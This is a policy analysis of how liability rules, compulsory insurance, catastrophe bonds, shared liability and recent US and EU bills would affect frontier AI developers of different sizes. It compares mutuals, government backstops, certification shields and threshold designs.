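An expensive policy works slightly better. If the insurer charges three times the expected loss, the $50m programme becomes the cheapest choice, because each reduction in risk saves three times as much on the premium. Trout's main hope, however, is oversight by the insurer. He expects an insurer with $2bn at stake to study how a catastrophe might happen, inspect the developer and refuse cover if it lacks proper safeguards.

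### Captives, mutuals and compulsory pools

Large companies, including Google and Microsoft, commonly use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive avoids an outside insurer's mark-up, needs less information from its parent, and can buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) directly. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), some AI companies that could not buy enough cover have considered a simpler form of self-insurance, setting aside investors' money for claims.

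In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) expects that if the law let captives satisfy a mandate, the richest developers would use them and leave the rest of the industry "out in the cold". He says smaller rivals would either go without cover or pay exorbitant premiums. He thinks insurers offer more cover when they have more customers. If, for example, it cost $50m a year to employ the engineers and modellers needed to insure frontier developers at all, five developers could pay $10m each. If the three richest left, the other two would have to pay $25m each before the insurer had set aside anything for accidents. Raising capital would also be harder, since five developers could build a $2bn fund by putting in $400m each, but two would need to put in $1bn each.

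Barring captives would remove a discount available only to rich firms. It would also make those firms buy insurance they hardly need under Shavell's theory, which holds that a company able to pay for the whole accident already has the right incentives. Trout replies that rich developers have other reasons to take too little care. Their founders may be overconfident, the companies are racing for market share, and rivals get much of the benefit of their safety research. A captive corrects none of this, because it follows its parent's wishes. Weil's plan is more lenient, since it would let a developer's investors stand in for an insurer.

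A strict mandate could also fail if no insurer sells the required cover. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer some hundreds of millions of dollars of cover at very high prices, but that the market would probably fail much above $500m. To keep a mandate from halting AI development for lack of insurance, he proposes two institutions to supply it.

He would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Frontier developers would insure one another and pay premiums that reflected their risks and level of activity. A mutual returns its surplus to members, so it should be cheaper than an ordinary insurer. Its members would all gain from safety research that reduced claims, and they could lend it engineers who understand the systems. The government would mainly need to signal that it would not oppose the arrangement.

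Newcomers would join an insurer run by their competitors. American law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but not from the rules against boycotts, so Trout says the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse an AI company. It could still set safety conditions that established developers already met and newcomers would struggle to afford. Some of these conditions would be sensible, and members would have a legitimate reason to be strict because they would pay for a reckless newcomer's accident. Trout notes that no single member would control the board, and in a 2024 paper he suggests regulating premiums to prevent monopoly pricing. These safeguards would be less effective against conditions that all the established members favoured.

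If developers failed to form a mutual, the government could compel ordinary insurers to sell the cover together through a pool called a joint underwriting association. Trout expects the pool to bring higher premiums and more hostile relations with developers than a mutual would, and he values it partly because the threat of it would encourage them to form a mutual. A new developer might still prefer the pool, because its rivals would have no say in the terms.

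Either institution would almost certainly have a monopoly. Trout regards this as an advantage, since competing insurers have less reason to pay for safety research that rivals can copy. But he warns that if the law keeps negligence as its standard, a monopoly insurer could hold down its claims by keeping the industry's standards low, because courts tend to judge reasonable care by what the industry normally does. Under strict liability, the insurer would gain nothing from this.

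### Who pays under the alternatives

Other schemes would make different people pay for a catastrophe. In the table, a developer with $5bn in assets causes $50bn of harm. The amounts of cover are invented, except for the $500m bond, whose size comes from the proposal for it.

| Scheme | Developer pays | Others pay | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $5bn | Nothing | $45bn |
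| $2bn insurance policy | $5bn | Insurer, $2bn | $43bn |
| Shared residual liability | $5bn | Rival developers, $45bn | Nothing, if the rivals can pay |
| $500m catastrophe bond | $5bn | Investors, $500m | $44.5bn |
| $2bn policy and a government backstop | $5bn | Insurer, $2bn, and taxpayers, $43bn | Nothing |

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier developers together pay whatever the responsible one could not. Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, modelled the scheme on the funds that American states use to pay insolvent insurers' claims. A formula would set each developer's share according to how risky it was, and might use its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. If three rivals had shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, they would pay $22.5bn, $13.5bn and $9bn of the $45bn shortfall.

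Friedman hopes that developers would then watch one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling AI systems, which they have too little reason to do now. They might also form mutuals to spread the new risk. He thinks developers could respond faster than regulators, who know less about the technology.

Friedman's simplest answer to moral hazard is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before anyone else pays. He is unsure about this, because bankruptcy might destroy a company close to a useful safety discovery, or hand its staff and technology to a less careful company. He also considers starting the shared payments earlier and treating them as loans.

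A poorly funded developer that causes the accident loses no more under the strict version than under ordinary liability, so its own incentive to be careful doesn't change. Any new pressure has to come from its rivals, which would be guaranteeing a competitor's debts and would have good reason to want it closely supervised or kept small. The formula would probably give a small developer a small share, since computing power and revenue grow with size, but even a small share could ruin it. A rival with $5bn could not pay the $9bn in the example, and the victims would again not be fully compensated unless the law passed its unpaid debt on to the other developers.

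In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return for taking the risk. If a defined catastrophe happened, the entity would pay out some or all of the money, and the investors would lose that amount. A government could require a minimum amount of bond cover as a condition of a licence.

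The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and a charge for uncertainty of four to six times that loss, so the yearly payment would be 10% to 14% of the money at risk. If five large developers each paid about $10m a year, they could support $350m to $500m of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could later grow to between $3bn and $5bn. The developers would be paying five to seven times the expected loss. In the first section's hypothetical industry, a tripled premium was enough to keep out a careful firm whose work was worthwhile.

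The rate on each developer's bonds would depend partly on an index of its safety practices, which an independent body would compile from audits. The index does not exist yet, although several organisations already test models for dangerous capabilities. A new developer with a good safety record could pay less than a large, careless one. Investors might refuse to buy a developer's bonds, which Reti and Weil say would suggest that the risk was higher than developers had assumed. If the law required the bonds, this refusal would also shut the developer down.

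The payout could depend on a court's decision, on total losses across the industry or on something measurable, such as a system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of resources. Court decisions are accurate but slow. Measurements are quick, but it is hard to choose one that reliably indicates a catastrophe. An industry-wide trigger avoids arguments over who was to blame, but gives each developer a weaker incentive to prevent accidents. AI bonds also have a drawback that hurricane bonds lack, because an accident that wiped out the investors' money would probably reduce the value of their technology shares too.

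Trout and colleagues think that a catastrophe costing more than the low tens of billions of dollars would be more than private insurers could bear. They imagine layers of cover, with insurers paying first, then a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds, and the government paying the rest. In return for its guarantee, the government could demand premiums, security measures and disclosure. If it asked for nothing, it would be subsidizing developers. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American backstop for terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy, has led to moral hazard.

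An earlier proposal, Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), would have the government charge for its guarantee according to risk. Every developer training a model above a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. If experts put the chance that a run would lead to a $1tn disaster at 1 in 10,000, a fair fee would be $100m. A smaller run with a tenth of the risk would cost $10m. Trout prefers this to Weil's punitive damages because a developer would know the fee in advance, while a jury's estimate might be erratic and come years later.

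The fees would depend on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Under a method known as the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. For example, if 30% said that a certain disaster was likely, but respondents had generally predicted that only 15% would, that answer would earn a bonus. Its unexpected popularity suggests that people were reporting what they privately knew. In theory, each person does best by answering honestly if most others do.

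Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests counting a developer's answers only when setting its competitors' fees. That removes the reason to understate, but it gives developers a reason to exaggerate the danger of their rivals' work. To protect the survey, he would make sure that most respondents were independent experts.

The government would spend the fees on safety research, adding most to the projects that attracted many contributors. Under Trout's formula, four developers giving $1m each would produce a project worth $16m, whereas one developer giving $4m would attract no extra funding. The scheme suits small developers better than a $2bn policy does, because no insurer could turn them away and their fees would grow with the size of their training runs. But they would have to pay before the model earned anything. In *Cristian Trout*, a MATS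 page describing his research projects, Trout writes that pricing the risk is the critical challenge for any good backstop.

**Insurers instead of paid certifiers.** Several American proposals would have private organisations certify that developers meet safety goals set by the government. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay their certifiers, and would go to lenient ones. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer could do the same job, but it would lose money if it approved a dangerous developer. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, neither of which requires it to judge an AI model. (Weil has since moved to the University of Houston.)

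The insurer would cover a developer's whole business for a year at a time, and would reassess it after a big change such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights. The insurer would charge more if a developer was hard to evaluate. Weil likes this because the developer could lower its premium by opening itself to inspection. A new company might pay the extra charge just because it had no history, though it might also have fewer products to inspect.

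Weil concedes that the method works only for harms an insurer could pay for. A catastrophe far beyond its means is so unlikely in any one year that the insurer can ignore it, and if it happens the insurer goes bankrupt. For those risks it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would add public oversight, require insurers to publish their assessments, make them liable for false ones, and use shared liability or a public backstop for the largest losses. His view is in tension with Trout's expectation that covering catastrophes would make insurers study them closely. Which of them is right probably depends on the policy limit, since even an insurer with $2bn to lose will ignore the difference between a $20bn disaster and a $2tn one.

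### The objection from cyber insurance

All of the schemes that rely on insurers assume that insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), insurance-law scholar Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity-policy scholar Josephine Wolff doubt this, based on the record of insurance against hacking and data breaches. American officials hoped in 2012 that such insurance would make companies more secure. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff say that it did little to improve security.

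Cyber insurers had poor data because companies hid most attacks and hackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They mostly relied on questionnaires to judge a customer's defences. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little or nothing.

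Insurers could also cut their losses without preventing any cyberattacks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how lawyers supplied by insurers discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, in case plaintiffs obtained the record. As a result, insurers learned less from each attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be worse for AI, where few people agree on which precautions work and many customers depend on the same few models. They would rather have the government require companies to report incidents and test their systems. They make an exception for accidents such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to model.

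Trout replies that insurers can make safeguards a condition of cover even if they can't price them, as cyber insurers now do with multi-factor authentication. Some also scan their customers' systems continuously instead of sending a questionnaire once a year. An insurer can test an AI system by attacking it, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor.

His more important reply is that premiums would lead developers to scale back. A premium based only on the size of a developer's business gives it no reason to be more careful, but it makes a larger business more expensive. Developers would pay now for some of the harm they might cause later, so they would operate on a smaller scale. He thinks this would help, because competition is probably making them deploy their models too fast and too widely.

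In the first section's invented industry, an insurer that could not tell whether firms took precautions charged $100m a year for full cover, which kept out the poor firm earning $60m. But any poor firm earning more than $100m would enter and take no precautions, which would make its risk five times as high. The $2bn limit would at least keep rich firms careful, because a firm with $20bn that insured only $2bn would still have $18bn of its own to lose and would find precautions worth their cost.

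If Schwarcz and Wolff are right about pricing, compulsory insurance would work mainly by reducing the amount of AI development and limiting who does it. Whether it kept out the right firms would depend on how premiums and requirements were set. A new company with few customers would pay little under a premium based on revenue, even if its model was dangerous, but a fixed $2bn requirement would burden it heavily, even if its model was safe.

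The evidence from Trout and colleagues fits the broad, shallow mandate better than the narrow one. Cyber insurers avoided thorough inspections partly because they feared losing customers to less demanding competitors. A monopoly insurer would not have that problem, but it would still have to find out which precautions work. Trout and colleagues also admit that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse of AI, which is a problem for a mandate that forbids insurers to exclude biological weapons from coverage.

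Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic about the supply of cover. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and point out that cyber insurance also began with tiny policies and is now a $16.6bn business in the United States. That growth is evidence that insurers can make money from such a risk, but it doesn't answer Schwarcz and Wolff, who agree that the market grew. Cyber insurance also took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify customers' defences, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

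These proposals depend on the law making developers liable, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, made this point to a group advising California on AI policy. Even if a state required developers to buy insurance, premiums would stop reflecting the risk if gaps in the law, exemptions, federal rules or weak enforcement kept victims from winning their claims. Friedman says his scheme has the same limitation, because rivals have little to fear from a debt that no court imposes. A catastrophe bond that paid out on a measured event would be a partial exception, because it would not need a court judgment.

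Trout's 2024 design includes strict liability, but a legislature might pass the insurance requirement without it. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would use up its $2bn policy, and the insurer spends $10m a year on inspections and administration. If victims were sure to win, expected claims would be $2m a year. If they won only one case in ten, expected claims would fall to $200,000, but the insurer would still spend $10m. The developer's premium would then go almost entirely to overheads, which burden a small company more than a large one, and making its models safer would barely lower the premium.

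## Bills and laws so far, and which developers they reach

No jurisdiction yet requires AI developers to carry insurance against a catastrophe. In 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission for a law that would require operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance and cap compensation for death and injury at €2m. The Commission later proposed a law without the insurance requirement, then withdrew the proposal in 2025.

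Legislators have worked instead on who can sue a developer and what a victim has to prove. Several of their measures apply only above a threshold, most often 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) used to train a model.

| Measure | Effect on liability | Status | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Raises it | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100m of computing |
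| Federal AI LEAD Act | Raises it | In Senate committee | All |
| ARCH Act | Raises it | Model bill | Over 10²⁶ operations, with a model capable of catastrophe |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Raises it | Model bill | Over 10²⁶ operations, or in control of a dangerous general model |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Raises it | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 | All who sell in the EU |
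| Illinois SB 3444 | Lowers it | Stalled in May 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations or over $100m of computing |
| California SB 813 | May lower it slightly | Law | Any that buys an audit |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | May lower it slightly | Law, with a pilot from October 2027 | Any that buys verification |

### Measures that raise liability

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to stop their models from causing mass casualties or at least $500m of damage. Only the state's attorney general could have sued under it. The penalty for a violation that caused harm would have been at most 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. A developer that spent $100m on that computing would have risked up to $10m for a first violation, plus any damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that its training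 threshold would give the public false comfort because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Start-ups also objected, although most trained models far below the threshold. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which gives victims no new right to compensation. SiliconANGLE's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law* (2025) describes it as a set of safety and disclosure duties.

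The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems under federal law. PolicyRisk's *S2937* lists four grounds for a suit: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. The last is a form of strict liability, but unlike Weil's version, it would still require the victim to show that the product was dangerous or defective.

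The AI LEAD Act has no size threshold. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, a company that uses someone else's system and substantially modifies it would count as its developer. A start-up that retrained a licensed model could therefore face a developer's liability without coming near the frontier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the law would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm happened earlier. Firms cannot have bought insurance against a rule that did not exist, so this provision would be hardest on those without reserves.

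Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages from March 2026, takes a similar approach. Developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the victim would not have to show that a better one existed, which would help when nobody has yet invented a suitable precaution.

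The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It would declare frontier development abnormally dangerous, as Weil wants judges to do, and make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1bn of property damage. Deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models, so a developer whose models killed nine people a month would reach the threshold for deaths within a year.

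The ARCH Act does not cap liability or require insurance. On Shavell's theory, this gives thinly funded developers an advantage. Two provisions limit the advantage. The definition of a developer includes any company with day-to-day authority over the training or release of a developer's models, so a rich parent could not avoid liability by moving frontier work into a poor subsidiary. Where several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could also collect full damages from any one of them. But passive investors are exempt, so an independent start-up with wealthy backers could still be judgment-proof.

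For five years, a developer that released its model's weights would be strictly liable for any foreseeable catastrophe caused by any version of the model. If a poor company adapted a rich company's model and caused a disaster, the rich company would be the obvious defendant, which gives it a reason to keep its weights private. Small frontier developers that build on released weights would then lose their starting point.

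In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute says start-ups would not be liable. This is true of the many that build on other companies' models. But the bill's exemptions depend on a company's role, so a start-up that trained a capable model with more than 10²⁶ operations would be a frontier developer. Universities are the only institutions with their own exemption.

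The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would apply to more of the industry. It would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, and victims would have to prove a defect. It would cover companies that use 10²⁶ operations or control a general model that could cause death, serious injury or severe psychological harm if it ran without human control. Because either test is enough, a fairly small model might count. Distributors and companies that use the model would share liability if they helped cause the harm. Developers would also have to keep six years of testing records and logs, and a court could hold missing records against them. Large companies could absorb the cost of keeping these records more easily.

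Congress became more interested in liability in the autumn of 2026. Around the end of September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Shavell's case for stronger rules is best when the victims are third parties. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and by 10 November they were preparing bills on testing, consumer protection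 and company liability for when they take control in January (EconoTimes 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, citing Reuters).

The European Union has moved ahead of the United States by passing a statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, so anyone who sells a defective system is strictly liable for the harm it does. Courts may presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. The old directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70m or more, and the new one drops that option.

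Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, lost data and damage to their own property, so a business ruined in a catastrophe gets nothing. In most countries a developer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may often be true of an unprecedented AI failure. The directive has no thresholds, but it exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A small software firm can also agree with a larger customer that the customer will not seek reimbursement from it for a victim's claim, though the victim can still sue the small firm directly.

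### What the thresholds measure

Four hypothetical developers show how much the choice of threshold matters. A giant trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations for $500m and has revenue of $10bn. A well-funded start-up uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations, spends $200m and has revenue of $50m. A thrifty start-up, also with revenue of $50m, finds cheaper computing and uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations for $60m. An adapter, with revenue of $20m, spends $1m retraining somebody else's model and sells the result.

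| Threshold | Giant | Funded start-up | Thrifty start-up | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $500m of revenue, plus a frontier model (Illinois SB 315) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100m (SB 1047) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Over 10²⁶ operations or over $100m (SB 3444) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Over 10²⁶ operations, and a model capable of catastrophe (ARCH Act) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
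| None (AI LEAD Act, EU directive) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A threshold set in computing operations covers companies with smaller budgets as computing gets cheaper. At a large developer's prices, 10²⁶ operations cost $100m. If prices fell by nine-tenths, a company could reach the threshold for $10m, although its model would by then be well behind the frontier. The ARCH Act's second test would keep such a model covered if it could still cause a catastrophe. SB 1047 would not have covered it, because that bill also required $100m in spending.

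Revenue thresholds instead exempt developers with low sales. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a safety law for developers with annual revenue above $500m. It requires annual outside audits from 2028, and victims cannot sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A revenue test is sensible for audits because their cost hardly depends on a company's size. A revenue test for liability would exempt the developers least able to pay for an accident. A company that had raised $3bn and trained a frontier model, but had not yet sold anything, would be exempt.

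None of these thresholds measures a developer's ability to pay. Congress or a state could set one that compares a developer's assets and insurance with the harm its model might do. Weil's insurance requirement would in effect make that comparison. Operations and revenue are much easier to check, though.

### Shields and certification

Illinois SB 3444 would protect developers from the kind of claim the ARCH Act would create. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would shield a developer from liability for a "critical harm" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a transparency report. Critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1bn of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or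 from an AI system that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

SB 3444 requires the protocol to describe the developer's testing, risk thresholds and safeguards, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. Suppose a developer promised to run one test for whether its model would help make a biological weapon, ran it, and released the model, which then helped somebody kill 500 people. Under negligence law, a jury could find that a reasonable developer would have tested more, but under the bill the case would fail unless the developer had been reckless.

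Wired reported that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, SB3444, and Tolomia (2026) repeated this in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. The bill has not advanced since. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day of its last committee deadline (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

A small developer could obtain this shield almost as easily as a large one, because it requires no certifier or insurance. A developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety rules for general models or by letting a federal agency test its models. The largest developers had a head start on federal testing, because the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).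 A developer below both thresholds would get no shield.

The shield is worth more to a rich developer. Suppose two developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of carelessly causing $20bn of harm. The one with $20bn in assets has an expected liability of $20m a year. The one with $1bn cannot pay more than that, so its expected liability is $1m a year. A complete shield would save them those amounts, removing the richer developer's main legal reason to take care but changing little for the poorer one, which was already largely immune.

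Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the White House, proposed in 2025 that private bodies licensed by the government should certify developers who volunteered, and that certified developers should not be liable when customers misused their models. In the example above, if certification cost $3m a year and protected a developer against the whole claim, the rich developer would gain $17m a year by buying it and the poor one would lose $2m. Such a shield favours firms that can pay the fee, and even more those with a lot to lose. The poor developer could still operate without a certificate, at an expected liability of $1m a year, and would struggle only if customers or investors insisted on one.

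California considered something close to Ball's idea but weakened it over successive drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects. In the first draft, certification would have been an affirmative defence to claims for injury or property damage, so a developer could have defeated such a claim by showing its certificate. A later draft made certification only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. In the version that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, a company's having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Audits are voluntary, and a company may pay its own auditor if the payment does not depend on the result.

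Connecticut's version is a pilot that ends in 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a state department will approve up to five organisations to verify AI models. When a private person sues for injury or property damage, a developer can show the court its verification, but only if the verifier was approved to check for that kind of harm. The developer cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency, and it loses the benefit if it was reckless, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for such schemes, calls this "evidentiary support" and considers it a real incentive to volunteer. Virginia has so far only ordered a study.

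Evidence of this sort is worth far less than a shield from liability. If an audit made the two developers in the example one-tenth less likely to lose in court, it would save the rich one $2m a year and the poor one $100,000. Neither would pay $3m for an audit for that saving alone. Audits would also help in smaller, more frequent lawsuits that both companies could afford to lose, which might make them worth the price. But audits could also hurt a developer in court. California's companion law on auditors, AB 1405, requires each audit report to set out remedies for the deficiencies it finds, and a victim's lawyer could use any deficiency the company had left unfixed against it.

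The California law may still come to favour large developers indirectly. The state must let companies reuse audits they bought for similar purposes, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls this a significant saving for those that have already paid for one. From 2028 the largest developers will need annual audits in Illinois anyway, so using one in a California court could cost them little extra, while a start-up would pay the full price of an audit.

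Courts look partly to industry practice, so once the leading developers all have audits, a company without one may also look careless. California's law rules out liability *solely* for failing to meet its standards, but it does not stop a jury from drawing conclusions from that failure. Investors could add to the pressure, since Mondaq advises them to follow up if a company has no audit record. A voluntary audit could therefore become a practical requirement for a small developer that wants funding. This prediction can't be tested until the state designates verifiers, and the rules for doing so are due by May 2027.

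The voluntary part may also be temporary. In his executive order of 18 September, Newsom asked for advice by mid-November on placing verifiers inside frontier companies and on a government-verified way to shut a model down. Weil would rather rely on an insurer's judgment than on a certifier paid by the developer, but none of the California or Connecticut provisions depends on an insurer's judgment.

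### Where federal law would override the states

The main federal proposal to override state law is the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Trahan and a California Republican, Jay Obernolte, published in June 2026. For three years, states could not regulate how companies build AI models. In exchange, developers with more than $500m in annual revenue and the most powerful models would have to publish safety plans and submit to outside audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1m per violation per day. As with SB 315, a poorly funded newcomer would avoid the heaviest duties until its revenue passed the threshold.

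The sponsors later divided the draft into eleven bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in July and was waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September. Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces for a vote in December. Trahan's office said that federal rules would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their rules on the *use* of AI and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

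That division does not settle what would happen to liability. Negligence is mostly judge-made law that applies to everybody, so a suit over a harmful product release looks fairly safe from the ban. A suit that blames the way a developer trained its model comes closer to regulating how companies build AI, and a state version of the ARCH Act, which names training as the dangerous activity, would come closer still. Unless Congress addressed the question expressly, courts would have to decide whether the ban covered such laws.

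The bills that deal directly with liability would leave more state law in place. The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Blackburn's draft would override some state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections. A developer could then meet a federal minimum and still face strict liability in one state and negligence in another. Illinois's liability shield, SB 3444, did not pass. It would have ceased to apply as soon as the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, even if the federal law contained no protection from lawsuits.

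## The case for excluding developers who cannot cover the harm they might cause

Legislators have based their thresholds on computing power and revenue, and no law so far requires a developer to show that it could pay for a disaster. Supporters of such a requirement argue that if a company profits from a dangerous model only because other people would bear most of the losses, its profit does not show that the model is worth running. They think a business that could not survive having to cover the harm should end.

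### The argument from correct pricing

On AXRP, Weil imagined a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100bn. Its expected gain is $50bn. If each life is valued at $10m, the expected harm to 8bn people is $80bn, so going ahead does more harm than good unless other people gain at least $30bn. But if the company is worth $1tn, its own expected loss is only $1m, so it goes ahead. Weil wants such a company to be "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world".

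The law also protects the company's investors. If they put $1bn into a start-up that causes $20bn of damage, they lose $1bn and the victims cannot pursue them for the rest. According to an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, this protection is a privilege granted by the state and is justified only if the harm a company might do is insured, regulated or otherwise compensated. On this view, a developer that cannot find insurance is asking to keep the privilege without meeting its condition.

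Robin Hanson sees compulsory insurance in much the same way. In *Foom Liability*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he describes it as making people who run a substantial risk of liability prove that they could pay. A small company would have to cover more under his formula than under the version Weil discussed on AXRP, because Hanson adds a fixed sum to the harm before multiplying. He doesn't specify the sum, but if it were $100m, the earlier example of a $100,000 accident with four dangerous features would cost about $8.1bn instead of $8.1m.

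In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that liability slows developers down only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want them to slow down. If a model earns $500m a year after other costs and its expected harm is $50m, the developer pays and continues. If the expected harm is $600m, the developer stops. This pricing argument does not assume that small developers are careless. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas had objected that state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replied that strict liability gives every developer the same task of making its systems safe enough to justify the liability they create. He added that if AI is as valuable as he and Frazier think, people will still have strong reasons to invest in it.

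That is a good answer to the fear that investment in AI would disappear, but it doesn't show that a particular small developer with a worthwhile model could raise the money for the premium in time, or that any insurer would sell it a policy.

### What follows when cover cannot be had

Weil accepts that a developer that can find neither an affordable insurance policy nor investors willing to put up enough capital "can't deploy the system". The restriction applies only to that system, and the company may try again. If a developer isn't confident that a model is safe, Weil would have it wait, perhaps six months, for better tools for seeing how the model works.

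Weil prefers compulsory insurance to a licence that a government grants or refuses. The regulator would decide only how much cover a system needed. A deployment should go ahead if its expected benefits to society exceed its expected costs, and Weil thinks that being able to afford cover against the worst outcomes is "a pretty good proxy" for that.

A large developer can fund itself from its other products during a six-month wait for insurance. A start-up with $300m in the bank that spends $60m a month runs out of money after five months. Even if insurers would eventually have covered both, the large developer would release its model later and the start-up would go out of business.

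### The winner's curse

The winner's curse is best known from auctions. If several oil companies bid for a field of uncertain size, the one that overestimates it most tends to win, and then loses money. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), the article Weil was answering when he wrote about tort law as the centerpiece of AI governance, presents the same idea as a weakness of liability. The companies that build and release models most eagerly may be those that think, however irrationally, that their models are the safest.

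This can happen even if developers are not reckless on average. Suppose five developers could each earn $50m a year from launching the same kind of model. An accident would cost the developer $20bn, and the true chance of one is 0.5% a year, so the expected loss is $100m a year and none of them should launch.

| Developer | Its estimate of the yearly chance | Loss it expects each year | Decision |
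|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | $20m | Launches |
| B | 0.3% | $60m | Holds back |
| C | 0.5% | $100m | Holds back |
| D | 0.7% | $140m | Holds back |
| E | 0.9% | $180m | Holds back |

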